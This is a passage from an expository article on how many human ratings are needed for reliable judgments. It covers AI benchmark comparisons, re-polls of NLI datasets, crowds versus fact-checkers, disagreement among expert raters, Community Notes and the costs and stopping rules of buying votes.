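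The researchers tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 human ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item, and looked for the smallest budget at which A's advantage was statistically significant. They measured the advantage in several ways, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches the humans' most common answer. Total variation compares the share of each answer, so a system that labels an item "toxic" 90% of the time doesn't match a population in which 60% do, even though the most common answer is the same. The table shows the results when noise made up 30% of B's probabilities.

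| Ratings that the simulation imitated | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: best number per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
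| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When A and B are compared on accuracy, collecting one rating per item is mostly better, partly because taking the most common of many answers hides B's noise. If A gives the right answer to an item 80% of the time and B does so 60% of the time, the majority of 100 answers will almost always be right for both. In a simulation based on the toxicity ratings, with less noise and a budget of 2,500 ratings, A scored higher than B 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 comments, but only 41% of the time with 100 ratings on each of 25 comments.

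Total variation favours many ratings per item because one answer gives very little information about the shares in a population. But this leaves very few items in the test. In the table, a budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because B is noisy on every kind of item, but a real system might fail only on sarcasm, and eight comments might include none. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new data to check their results.

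In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for studying the range of opinion, and that researchers often need more than ten. For testing whether a system matches the majority, they recommend adding items rather than raters.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations with numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. One measure was the average distance between a system's mean rating of an item and the humans' mean rating. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough to reliably detect a small difference between two systems. With 1,000 items, this required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all, which few test sets have. For a fixed budget, up to 100 ratings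 per item could be worthwhile.

Adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, however, when Homan and colleagues only counted the items on which A came closer than B to the human mean. If A misses the mean by 0.10 and B by 0.12, a slight change in either figure usually leaves A closer, so measuring each item more precisely adds little.

### Raters who judge many items

Both simulations assume that new people rate each item. In practice, one person often rates dozens of items, and a strict rater will shift all of those ratings in the same direction. Having the same people rate more items does not cancel that error.

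Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by repeatedly sampling from real ratings with identified raters. In the toxicity data, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers sampled ratings separately for each comment, 500 ratings were enough to show a significant difference in accuracy, but they needed 2,500 when they sampled whole batches with their raters. They tested only a few totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

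The best number of raters per item also rose for measures that compare the share of each answer. For the average difference in these shares, it rose from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. On the chatbot conversations, which all 123 raters had judged, it rose from 40 to 100 when the researchers kept each rater's answers together. For accuracy on the toxicity data, the best number stayed at one, but the total budget had to grow.

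These results matter for ranking systems with a small panel. If five people each judge 1,000 items, the 5,000 ratings contain information about only five people's standards.

### The case for one label per item

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that a researcher with a large enough fixed budget of human labels is most likely to identify the more accurate of two systems by collecting one label per item. The proof covers a common type of comparison, in which the systems answer yes-or-no questions and the researcher uses the majority label for each item as its correct answer, then picks the system that matches more of these answers.

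A short calculation shows why. If labels are right with probability q and the systems' accuracies differ by e, the better system gains an average lead of (2q − 1)e per item. Using three labels per item raises q to the accuracy of a majority of three, which multiplies this average lead by

1 + 2q(1 − q)

Using three labels per item instead of one makes the average lead at most 1.5 times as large. But it also means a third as many items, which makes the chance error in that lead √3, or about 1.73, times as large, so the extra noise outweighs the better labels. This argument only approximates the chance of picking the wrong system, and the full proof needs more precise tools.

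Suppose the two systems are right 80% and 75% of the time, each label is right 75% of the time, and all mistakes are independent. With 1,500 labels and a coin toss to settle ties, the researcher has these chances of picking the better system:

| Labels per item | Items | Chance of picking the better system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 95% |
| 3 | 500 | 90% |
| 5 | 300 | 88% |

The theorem assumes that raters are right more than half the time on every item. It also requires labels to be at least as accurate on items that only the better system gets right as on items that only the worse system gets right. The second condition can fail if the worse system has learned to copy the raters' mistakes. More labels per item can then help, because taking the majority label removes some of the mistakes that favour the worse system.

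The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt found no convincing exception in nearly five billion numerical combinations, many of them with small budgets. They leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. Collecting two labels, and a third only when the first two differ, might also compete with single labels.

One label per item is a poor choice for measuring a system's accuracy, as opposed to determining which system is better. If a system is right 80% of the time and the labels are right 75% of the time, the two will match on only 65% of items. Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where finding new items is expensive. They recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample to check whether the instructions are ambiguous.

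Their result fits the accuracy results in *Forest vs Tree*. The larger numbers of judgments per item come from studies that try to match average ratings or the full range of opinion, and one answer per item gives too little information for that.

None of these recommendations gives the number of votes needed to settle one contested claim. A comparison of systems can tolerate many wrong labels because their effects partly cancel over a large set. In the example with 1,500 single labels, a quarter of the labels are wrong, but the better system still wins 95% of the time. With only one claim, mistakes can't cancel across items, and the number of votes needed depends on that claim's margin. If support is 52%, the majority is wrong 34% of the time even with 101 votes, which is about as many as Homan and colleagues suggest for any item.

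## What larger polls of the same claims found

Researchers have tested small polls by asking many more people about the same claims. The largest such test used sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, two of the datasets on which Kohli tested language models. Raters take the first sentence as context and call the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each pair originally had five votes.

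Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 pairs on which exactly three of the five raters had agreed. They called the dataset ChaosNLI. The most common answer changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

These pairs had narrow original majorities, so the same rates would not apply to a whole dataset. The changed pairs made up about 4% of the SNLI collection and 5% of the MNLI collection, each of which had roughly 10,000 pairs. Some pairs with larger original majorities would presumably change too, but probably not many. In a pilot that collected 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI pairs with unanimous original votes, raters disagreed far less than on the pairs with narrow majorities.

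### How many changes chance would produce

If there are two possible answers and every level of support is equally likely beforehand, a 3 to 2 vote leaves a 34% chance that most of the population favors the other answer. ChaosNLI's raters chose among three answers. If every combination of three shares is equally likely beforehand, the chance that another answer leads in the population is 36% when the other two votes went to the same answer, and 30% when they went to different ones. The observed rates of 25% and 32% are similar or a little lower.

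Nobody knows whether all levels of support were equally likely, but the new votes allow a check that doesn't assume they were. When people are split between two answers, the chance that a 3 to 2 vote favours the minority equals the minority's share. In the 450 MNLI pairs that Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, the leading answer typically had about 65 of the 100 new votes. A 3 to 2 vote would then favour the wrong side about 35% of the time, or somewhat less often if a few votes went to the third answer. Sampling error alone could explain roughly as many changes as Nie and colleagues found.

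Nie and colleagues also re-polled 1,532 two-answer items from AlphaNLI, each with only one original label. They used the whole collection instead of selecting close calls. The majority of the 100 new votes differed from the original label on 11% of the items. One vote can therefore match the larger poll more often on typical items than five votes do on items already known to be close.

Even 100 votes don't always give a repeatable verdict. Nie and colleagues took 200 pairs from each dataset and collected another 100 votes per pair from new participants. The two polls had the same leading answer on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Some reversals are expected, since two polls of about 100 votes give opposite verdicts 27% of the time when support is 55%.

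### A rare draw or a different question

In one SNLI pair, a person glides with a huge parachute, and raters judged whether the person is "falling to safety". The first five voted 3 to 2 that this was definitely correct, and the next hundred split 50 to 50 between "correct" and "neither". These results are consistent, because five votes from an evenly divided population usually split 3 to 2. The hundred votes don't show which answer has more support either, since they are compatible with anything from about 40 to 60% support for "correct".

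Another pair is much harder to explain by chance. The context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that a woman is listening to music. Three of the first five raters called the statement correct and two said "neither". Of the next hundred, 7 called it correct and 93 said "neither". If 7% of the population from which the first five were drawn would have said "correct", a sample of five would include three or more such raters only 0.3% of the time.

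But this pair comes from a collection of about 10,000, and Nie and colleagues printed it as an example of a changed majority. If opinion were divided 93 to 7 on half of the collection, the original majority would have favored the unpopular answer by chance on about 15 of those pairs. One example is therefore weak evidence of anything besides chance. A better test would be to count all the reversals this extreme. Chance could explain a few dozen, but not if they made up most of the 378 changed SNLI pairs.

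The two polls also differed in ways that could have changed the opinions they measured. Nie and colleagues screened their raters with five easy questions, which 40% of applicants failed, and later blocked 14% for doing poorly on practice and hidden test questions. Raters who got one of these questions wrong saw the expected answer. This probably made them more careful, but it also taught them to interpret the task in the same way.

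The instructions changed too. The original raters assumed that both sentences described the same people and events, while Nie and colleagues left this to each rater's judgment. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption can matter. In one SNLI pair, a race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the statement is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five original raters called the statement incorrect, which makes sense if both sentences describe the same road, but "neither" is the better answer if they might describe different ones.

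In samples of 500 pairs from each half of ChaosNLI, nearly half had this ambiguity, and "neither" was more often the leading answer on those pairs. The headphones pair fits the pattern, because the woman listening to music may not be the woman on the bench. A pair about the Mughal Empire also fits. Its context mentions a prime minister and its statement says his son-in-law held that office, but the two men could have held it at different times. None of the first five raters chose "neither" for this pair, but 45 of the next hundred did.

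The new instructions can't explain every large change. In one MNLI pair, a man sees someone cocking a pair of pistols, and the statement is that he saw that person preparing to fire. Opinion moved away from "neither", which got 3 of the first 5 votes but only 5 of the next 100. More careful raters could explain both this change and the one about headphones. To separate the possible causes, researchers would have to give the old and new instructions to raters drawn at random from the same pool.

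### Laypeople and fact-checkers

For news articles, the crowd's ratings can be compared with those of professional fact-checkers, which are closer to an independent answer, although the professionals disagree too. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected, many of them because they seemed likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of these participants also saw who had published each article.

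All three fact-checkers chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for only 49% of the articles. Two out of three agreed on another 42%, and all three differed on the remaining 9%. On a more detailed accuracy scale, the average correlation between pairs of fact-checkers was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. It was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

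Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. With eight laypeople who saw the publisher, or twelve who didn't, the correlation between the crowd's average rating and the fact-checkers' average rating was no longer significantly below 0.62, the fact-checkers' correlation with one another. With 22 who saw the publisher, it reached 0.66, which was significantly higher.

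This comparison favors the crowd, because an average of three ratings contains less noise than a single rating. If the fact-checkers are interchangeable, a fourth would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the first three, which is higher than the crowd of 22 achieved. The crowd still did well for people who had spent about half a minute on each article and done no research.

Larger crowds soon stopped improving. Allen and colleagues measured how often a crowd would give a true article a higher rating than one that wasn't true, taking the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. With about 26 people, the figure levelled off at 86% if they saw the publisher and 83% if they didn't. Where it levelled off depended heavily on whether the fact-checkers agreed:

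| Articles | Number | How often the crowd ranks a true article higher, at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| All three fact-checkers agreed | 102 | 90–92% |
| Fact-checkers disagreed | 105 | 74–78% |

More votes of the same kind can't overcome these plateaus, just as they can't overcome the error floor for raters who share mistakes. The lower plateau may occur because laypeople find these articles harder or because the fact-checkers' verdict is wrong, and the data don't separate the two causes. When two of three fact-checkers outvote the third, a crowd that sides with the third counts as mistaken even if it is right.

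Choosing better raters mainly reduced the number needed. People with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking. About half as many of the more knowledgeable people were enough to match the correlation between fact-checkers. But a crowd of 26 drawn only from the more knowledgeable half was not significantly better than an ordinary balanced crowd.

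### Claims with more than one reading

Votes can also split because raters are answering slightly different questions. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the MNLI pairs into ten categories by the probable cause of disagreement. In their first round of 400 pairs, the most common cause, at 29%, was a conclusion that was likely but not certain. The meaning of a word was the cause in another 17%, and uncertainty about whether both sentences referred to the same person or event in 12%. These figures leave out pairs with several causes.

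One context describes a place, apparently a stadium, that isn't large enough and had about forty thousand people squeezed into it. Three of the original raters said it follows that the place "doesn't hold many people", and two said the opposite. The raters may well have agreed about the number of seats and disagreed about what counts as many. More votes would show which use of the word is more popular, but to learn about the stadium, it would be better to ask whether it holds more than 50,000 people.

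Some statements make two claims that need separate verdicts. In another pair, a park opened in 1935 and received Corbett's name after India became independent, and the statement to judge is that the park "used to be named after Corbett". Of 100 raters, 36 called this correct, 34 said "neither" and 30 called it incorrect. With those shares, a fixed-size poll would need about 4,700 votes to identify the most popular answer with a 5% error, and that answer would still have only 36% support.

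The phrase "used to be" suggests that the name has since changed, which the context doesn't mention. One can therefore split the statement in two:

- At some time, the park had Corbett's name.
- The park no longer has Corbett's name.

The context states the first and leaves the second open. A handful of raters could probably settle each, and the two verdicts together would be more informative than a narrow win for any of the three original answers.

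When a conclusion is only likely, it also helps to ask raters for a probability. In one example, someone says "It's absurd" and Sir James nods. Of 100 raters, 63 called it correct to say that Sir James thinks it's absurd, and 35 said "neither". Perhaps nearly all of them thought he probably agreed, but they set different standards for "definitely". Their probabilities would show whether they disagree about Sir James or only about the word.

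Ambiguous claims don't always divide people. Jiang and de Marneffe found that at least 80 of 100 raters chose the same answer for up to a quarter of the context-statement pairs in a category. In one pair, the context gives the share of a company's hospital beds that are empty, and the statement attributes that figure to a report. The context mentions no report, but 97 of 100 raters accepted the statement. Here the larger poll settled what most raters think, even though a strict reader would reject their answer.

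### Missing context

Giving people more information can increase their disagreement as well as reduce it. In a study by Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the same five people judged a statement first from a photograph's caption and then from the photograph itself, so a change in the votes could not come from a change of raters. Disagreement fell on 63 of the 225 statements and rose on 85.

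A photograph can show whether a man is smiling, for example, but people may also disagree about whether his expression is a smile. The study doesn't show that photographs usually increase disagreement, though. All five raters had agreed on 105 of the statements after reading the caption, so disagreement on those could only stay at zero or rise, and the average change was too small to distinguish from chance.

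The raters' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 5.4 when all five agreed and still about 4.7 when they split 3 to 2, so divided raters were not just guessing. Before collecting more judgments on a contested claim, it makes sense to find out what information the two sides disagree about. Riedler and colleagues asked for a written explanation with every vote, which can show this. In 157 cases, a rater gave the same answer for the caption and the photograph but for different reasons.

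### Experts with different standards

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily help when the question doesn't specify the standard for judging. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health problems, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The psychiatrists first had a 90-minute training session with written descriptions of every score. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings was still only between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the quality. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention disorders.

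The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the more lenient one scored 4.

Interviews with the two psychiatrists showed why their scores differed. The stricter one gave high scores only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Each applied a standard consistently, so their average score of 3 would not represent either opinion.

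Suppose a company wants to know whether a response has adequate boundaries, meaning a score of at least 3. A response without the reminder passes under the lenient standard and fails under the strict one. If psychiatrists held only those two standards, a poll of a thousand of them would measure how many hold each. The percentage would be nearly the same for every such response, so the company would learn very little about the responses.

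The company could instead split the question:

- Does the response say that it comes from an AI and not a professional?
- Does it claim to be therapy?
- Does it suggest professional help?

Almost anyone can answer these questions by reading the response. The company still has to decide, once and as a matter of policy, whether a chatbot must give the reminder every time. It might well poll psychiatrists first, but it would be asking about the rule, not about 360 separate responses.

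Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was mostly about values and that better measurement can't resolve it. That seems too pessimistic for this quality, because a clearer rule probably would have made the scores agree, although the psychiatrists might still have disagreed about the rule. The study had only one person for each approach, so it can't show how common each standard is among psychiatrists. The interviews show that asking raters for their reasons can be more useful than asking more raters.

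### Verdicts that depend on who votes

A perfectly clear claim can still get different verdicts from different populations. Suppose the forum has two groups of users, and 80% of the first group would call a comment offensive but only 30% of the second would. Overall support then depends on how many voters come from each group. If w is the first group's share of the voters, support is

p = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

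| First group's share of voters | Overall support | Majority verdict | Votes needed for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | not offensive | 67 |
| 30% | 45% | not offensive | 269 |
| 40% | 50% | none | no number is enough |
| 50% | 55% | offensive | 269 |
| 60% | 60% | offensive | 67 |

Nobody changes their mind anywhere in this table. The verdict reverses when the first group grows from 30 to 50% of the voters.

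If the moderator knows which group each user belongs to, polling the groups separately takes far fewer votes. Seven votes are enough to find the majority view in the first group and 17 in the second, with at most a 5% chance of error in each. After those 24 votes, the moderator would probably know that one group finds the comment offensive and the other doesn't, which explains the 55% better than another few hundred votes from the whole forum would.

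Knowing the groups also reduces the number of votes needed for the overall verdict. If exactly half of the users belong to each group, the moderator can take half of the votes from each instead of leaving the proportions to chance. Reaching a 5% error then takes about 200 votes, compared with about 270 under simple random sampling. This works only if the moderator knows the groups' true proportions.

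Statistics can't determine whose opinions should count. The moderator might want the opinion of all registered users, those who read that part of the forum, or the people the comment is about. Allen and colleagues balanced their crowds between Democrats and Republicans, which is reasonable when the two parties are about the same size. They warn that elsewhere a large majority could use the same kind of poll to certify falsehoods about a minority.

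Another possibility is to require a majority in each group. The moderator's comment would then stay up whatever the mix, because only 30% of the second group object to it. This rule protects a small group from being outvoted, but also gives it a veto.

### Agreement across viewpoints

X, formerly Twitter, uses a similar rule to decide which corrections to display. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X states that a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) dates the programme's launch to January 2021 and lists the conditions for taking part, which include six months on the platform and a verified phone number.

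X's software infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings rather than asking about their politics. It places people who tend to like the same notes close together on a scale, then estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's general generosity, how much from a match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and how much from the note's broader appeal. Only the last part counts towards displaying the note. Meta's Community Notes, a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also uses past ratings to help judge whether people have different views.

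If 80% of raters belong to one political camp, a partisan note that appeals to 90% of that camp and 10% of the other gets 74% support in a simple count. It beats a note that appeals to 65% of both camps. Once the software allows for viewpoint, the second note should score higher, because much of the first note's support comes from raters who share its politics. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a report from the think tank R Street, explains that the software doesn't use a simple majority because that would let partisan blocs promote the notes they favour.

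Most Community Notes never appear. R Street studied notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that fewer than 9% of those written by people reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of those written by AI programs. A lack of ratings can't be the only reason. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs analysed 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings, an average of about 80 per note, although popular notes presumably get far more than most.

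Disagreement between the camps is a likelier obstacle for political claims. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes on political content often failed to reach the required consensus. A true correction may stay hidden because one camp rejects it, so a missing note is not evidence that a post is accurate, though readers may take it that way. Allen and colleagues describe the same danger with fact-checks, where people can assume that a claim without a warning has passed a check.

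Eight AI programs wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that human raters still decide which notes appear. The programs can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, so X filters out unpromising notes to save the raters' time.

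The raters also choose which notes to rate, so their votes are not a random sample of any population. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that earned helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to rate it as unhelpful, and it lost that status about a day later. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the reversal, but such a campaign would have been much harder if raters had been selected at random.

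X has since tried to limit coordinated voting. According to Social Media Today, its software looks for unusual correlations between contributors' ratings and treats coordinated ratings as if they came from one user. A thousand followers who obey the same request would then count as one vote, if the software detects them.

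## What votes cost and when to stop buying them

Volunteers rate Community Notes without pay, but most organisations that need judgments have to buy them. The total cost includes more than the raters' pay, and whether another vote is worth its price depends on how harmful a wrong verdict would be.

### The price of one vote

Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes per item for ChaosNLI and paid up to 50 cents for ten judgments, or at most 5 cents each. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) paid 60 cents per judgment for the same kind of sentence pairs, because each rater also had to explain the answer in writing.

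Expert judgments can cost much more than this, or less. The table includes three sets of test questions for AI systems: *BanTMedQA* (2026) on medicine in Bangla, *KoBLEX* (2025) on Korean law, and *ProMedical* (2026) on medical advice.

| Source | Raters | Time per judgment | Price per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | crowd workers | 10–13 seconds | up to 5 cents |
| *BanTMedQA* | physicians in Bangladesh | 1 minute | 5 taka, about 4 US cents |
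| Jiang and colleagues | crowd workers, with explanations | 2–3 minutes | 60 cents |
| *KoBLEX* | legal experts | 2 minutes | 94 cents |
| *ProMedical* | physicians | 30 minutes | $4 |

A physician's vote in Bangladesh thus costs slightly less than a crowd worker's vote on Mechanical Turk. Hourly rates vary just as widely. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice in Chinese, paid $15 an hour to experts with master's degrees in law. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to evaluate AI systems, says it pays an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026), and its postings range from $10 to $150. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paid US physicians $200 an hour to judge whether patients needed a visit or a test.

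An illustrative price of $30 per vote buys nine minutes of such a physician's time, or 21 minutes at Mercor's average rate. The 268 votes that the bell-curve formula gives for the moderator's comment would cost $13.40 at 5 cents each and $8,040 at $30 each. The lead rule takes 136 votes on average at 55% support, which would cost $6.80 or $4,080. Using the prior-posterior-ratio rule, which doesn't require a guess at the margin, would cost about $58 or $34,500.

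### Screening, training and waiting

Raters who click at random are cheap to hire, but their votes make the result less reliable. ChaosNLI's raters had to pass a five-question entry test and then do ten to twelve practice questions. After that, about one in ten of their questions was a hidden test. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on the hidden tests fell below 75% or who failed four in a row.

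Accepted raters supplied an average of about 92 votes each on the SNLI pairs. If each answer to a screening, practice or test question also cost 5 cents, including answers from rejected applicants, a usable vote would cost between 6 and 7 cents. The extra 1 to 2 cents is modest only because each rater judged so many pairs.

For one contested claim, the same screening would cost nearly twenty times as much as the votes. A poll of 268 people needs 268 different raters, and if 40% fail the entry test, about 447 people would have to take it. The entry tests and practice questions would cost about $260 at 5 cents each. Using raters who have already passed a test for other work is much cheaper. The moderator also has reason to avoid strict screening, because every user's opinion counts and a demanding test would change the population being polled.

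Screening raters can save more than it costs when claims have correct answers. The accuracy of ChaosNLI's raters on the hidden tests rose to about 92%, which Nie and colleagues describe as comparable to a majority of five votes in earlier work, so one screened vote might replace five others. But more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed on each hidden test question, so this accuracy is evidence that the raters were attentive, not that they could settle a close claim.

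Experts need preparation too. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, paid doctoral students $15 an hour, including for sessions where they practised applying the same standards. The three psychiatrists in the mental health study attended a 90-minute training. At $200 an hour, that would cost $300 per person, as much as ten votes at $30 each.

Votes also take time to collect. ChaosNLI's 464,500 votes took about a month, largely because of the quality checks. A stopping rule can be even slower if each vote has to arrive before the next rater starts. If every answer takes an hour, the moderator's average poll of 136 votes takes almost six days. Asking 20 people at a time shortens this to seven or eight hours, but some votes will still be in progress when one side reaches the required lead. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis point out that the buyer can't always cancel these, and that the surplus is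 at most one less than the size of the batch. With batches of 20, the moderator would pay for about ten surplus votes on average. These would cost about 50 cents at 5 cents a vote, which is little to pay for saving five days, but about $300 at $30 a vote.

### When two more votes are worth buying

More votes are worth buying if the expected fall in error, multiplied by the cost of a wrong verdict, exceeds their price:

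(error now − error after k more votes) × cost of a wrong verdict > k × price of a vote

Suppose each vote on a factual claim is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Going from 9 votes to 11 lowers the error rate from 9.9% to 7.8%, a fall of 2.06 percentage points. At 5 cents each, the two extra votes are worth buying if a wrong verdict would cost more than $0.10/0.0206, or $4.86. At $30 each, they are worth buying only if a wrong verdict would cost more than $2,915.

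| Votes | Error | Break-even cost of a wrong verdict, votes at 5 cents | Break-even cost, votes at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 30.0% to 21.6% | $1.19 | $714 |
| 5 to 7 | 16.3% to 12.6% | $2.70 | $1,620 |
| 9 to 11 | 9.9% to 7.8% | $4.86 | $2,915 |
| 15 to 17 | 5.0% to 4.0% | $10.27 | $6,163 |
| 25 to 27 | 1.7% to 1.4% | $31.12 | $18,673 |

Each pair of votes lowers the error by less than the pair before, so the buyer can stop at the first pair that isn't worth its price. If a mistake costs $100 and a vote costs 5 cents, the best poll has 37 votes, costs $1.85 and is wrong 0.5% of the time. If a mistake costs $10,000 and a vote costs $30, the best poll has 21 votes, costs $630 and is wrong 2.6% of the time.

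A buyer who sets an error tolerance implicitly puts a price on mistakes. The next table shows how much a wrong verdict must cost to justify the last two votes, at 5 cents each, in the smallest polls that keep the error within 5%.

| Share on the majority side | Votes for a 5% error | Implied cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | $1.40 |
| 80% | 7 | $4.10 |
| 70% | 17 | $10 |
| 60% | 67 | $39 |
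| 55% | 269 | $160 |
| 51% | 6,763 | $4,000 |

A moderator who insists on a 5% error rate for every comment therefore spends as if a mistake at 51% support were 25 times as costly as one at 55%. That is hard to defend if mistakes matter less when the margin is small. Microsoft's customers struggled to price a wrong answer, but they could check whether the price implied by their error tolerance was absurd.

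### Looking further than one vote ahead

Applying the stopping condition to one vote at a time can make the buyer stop too early. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote that makes the total even never lowers the chance of error, so a buyer who looked only one vote ahead would always stop after the first, even if a mistake cost a million dollars.

The problem is worse when one side has a clear lead. Suppose both answers were equally likely at first, raters are right 70% of the time, and the count is 6 to 3. The leading answer has a 7.3% chance of being wrong. Neither of the next two votes can change the verdict, so both are worthless by that standard. But if the buyer continues until one side is five votes ahead, the chance of error falls to 1.4%, which takes about 5.7 more votes on average. At 5 cents each, those votes cost about 29 cents and are worth buying if a mistake costs more than about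 $5.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) describes the same problem in medical diagnosis. A single test that can't change the doctor's decision has no value, but two such tests together may be worth more than they cost. The method first looks for a single test worth its cost. If there is none, it ranks the tests and calculates the value of doing the first two, the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, it recommends the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation once the result is in. For large groups, it uses a bell curve to approximate the results instead of working through every possible combination.

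Looking only one step ahead sometimes does little harm. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. Unlike a medical test, which can be strong enough to change a diagnosis by itself, a single vote on a close claim is almost never strong enough to change the conclusion.

Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, studied Galaxy Zoo, where more than 100,000 volunteers cast 34 million votes on the types of 886,000 galaxies. The project accepted an answer if at least 80% of a large number of voters agreed, and otherwise called the galaxy undecidable. A statistical model could predict the final outcome 88% of the time from the galaxy's visual features, before anyone had voted, and 98% of the time once many votes were in. One vote rarely changed the prediction, so a method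 that considered the value of each vote on its own stopped collecting votes too early.

They simulate the rest of the poll many times. Each simulation continues until no votes are left, then draws a final answer. The program then works backwards through the sequence and compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing at each point. It judges early stops against the end of the poll, so it doesn't rely too much on the model's estimates after only a few votes, which were often overconfident.

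*POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler alternative. The program can evaluate every sequence of decisions up to a fixed number of steps, take the first step of the best one, and repeat with the new vote included. This works if it looks far enough ahead. At 6 to 3, it must look at least four votes ahead, because fewer votes cannot give the other side a majority.

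### Junior or senior investigators

A buyer may also have to choose between cheap votes and accurate ones. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis studied this choice at a bank where software flags possible money laundering and investigators decide which alerts to escalate. The data cover 1,000 alerts with known answers and 42,000 votes. Junior investigators were right 74.7% of the time and senior ones 84.0%, and a senior vote cost about 50% more. The table shows what the lead rule would cost, measured in junior votes.

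| Pool | Required lead | Predicted accuracy | Average votes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 3 | 96.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Junior | 4 | 98.7% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Senior | 2 | 96.5% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Senior | 3 | 99.3% | 4.4 | 6.5 |

To reach the 98% accuracy the bank wanted, juniors need a lead of 4 and seniors a lead of 3. At those leads, seniors cost 17% less and are slightly more accurate. If the bank accepted 96.3%, seniors with a lead of 2 would be as accurate as juniors with a lead of 3 and cost 27% less, according to the paper's figures. The paper contradicts these figures when it suggests that using juniors with a lead of 3 could save the most.

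The lead rule's formulas also show how much more a senior vote is worth. More accurate raters need a smaller lead, in inverse proportion to ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is their accuracy. They also reach a given lead in fewer votes, in inverse proportion to 2q − 1. Two pools therefore cost the same for equal quality if pay per vote is proportional to

(2q − 1) × ln(q/(1 − q))

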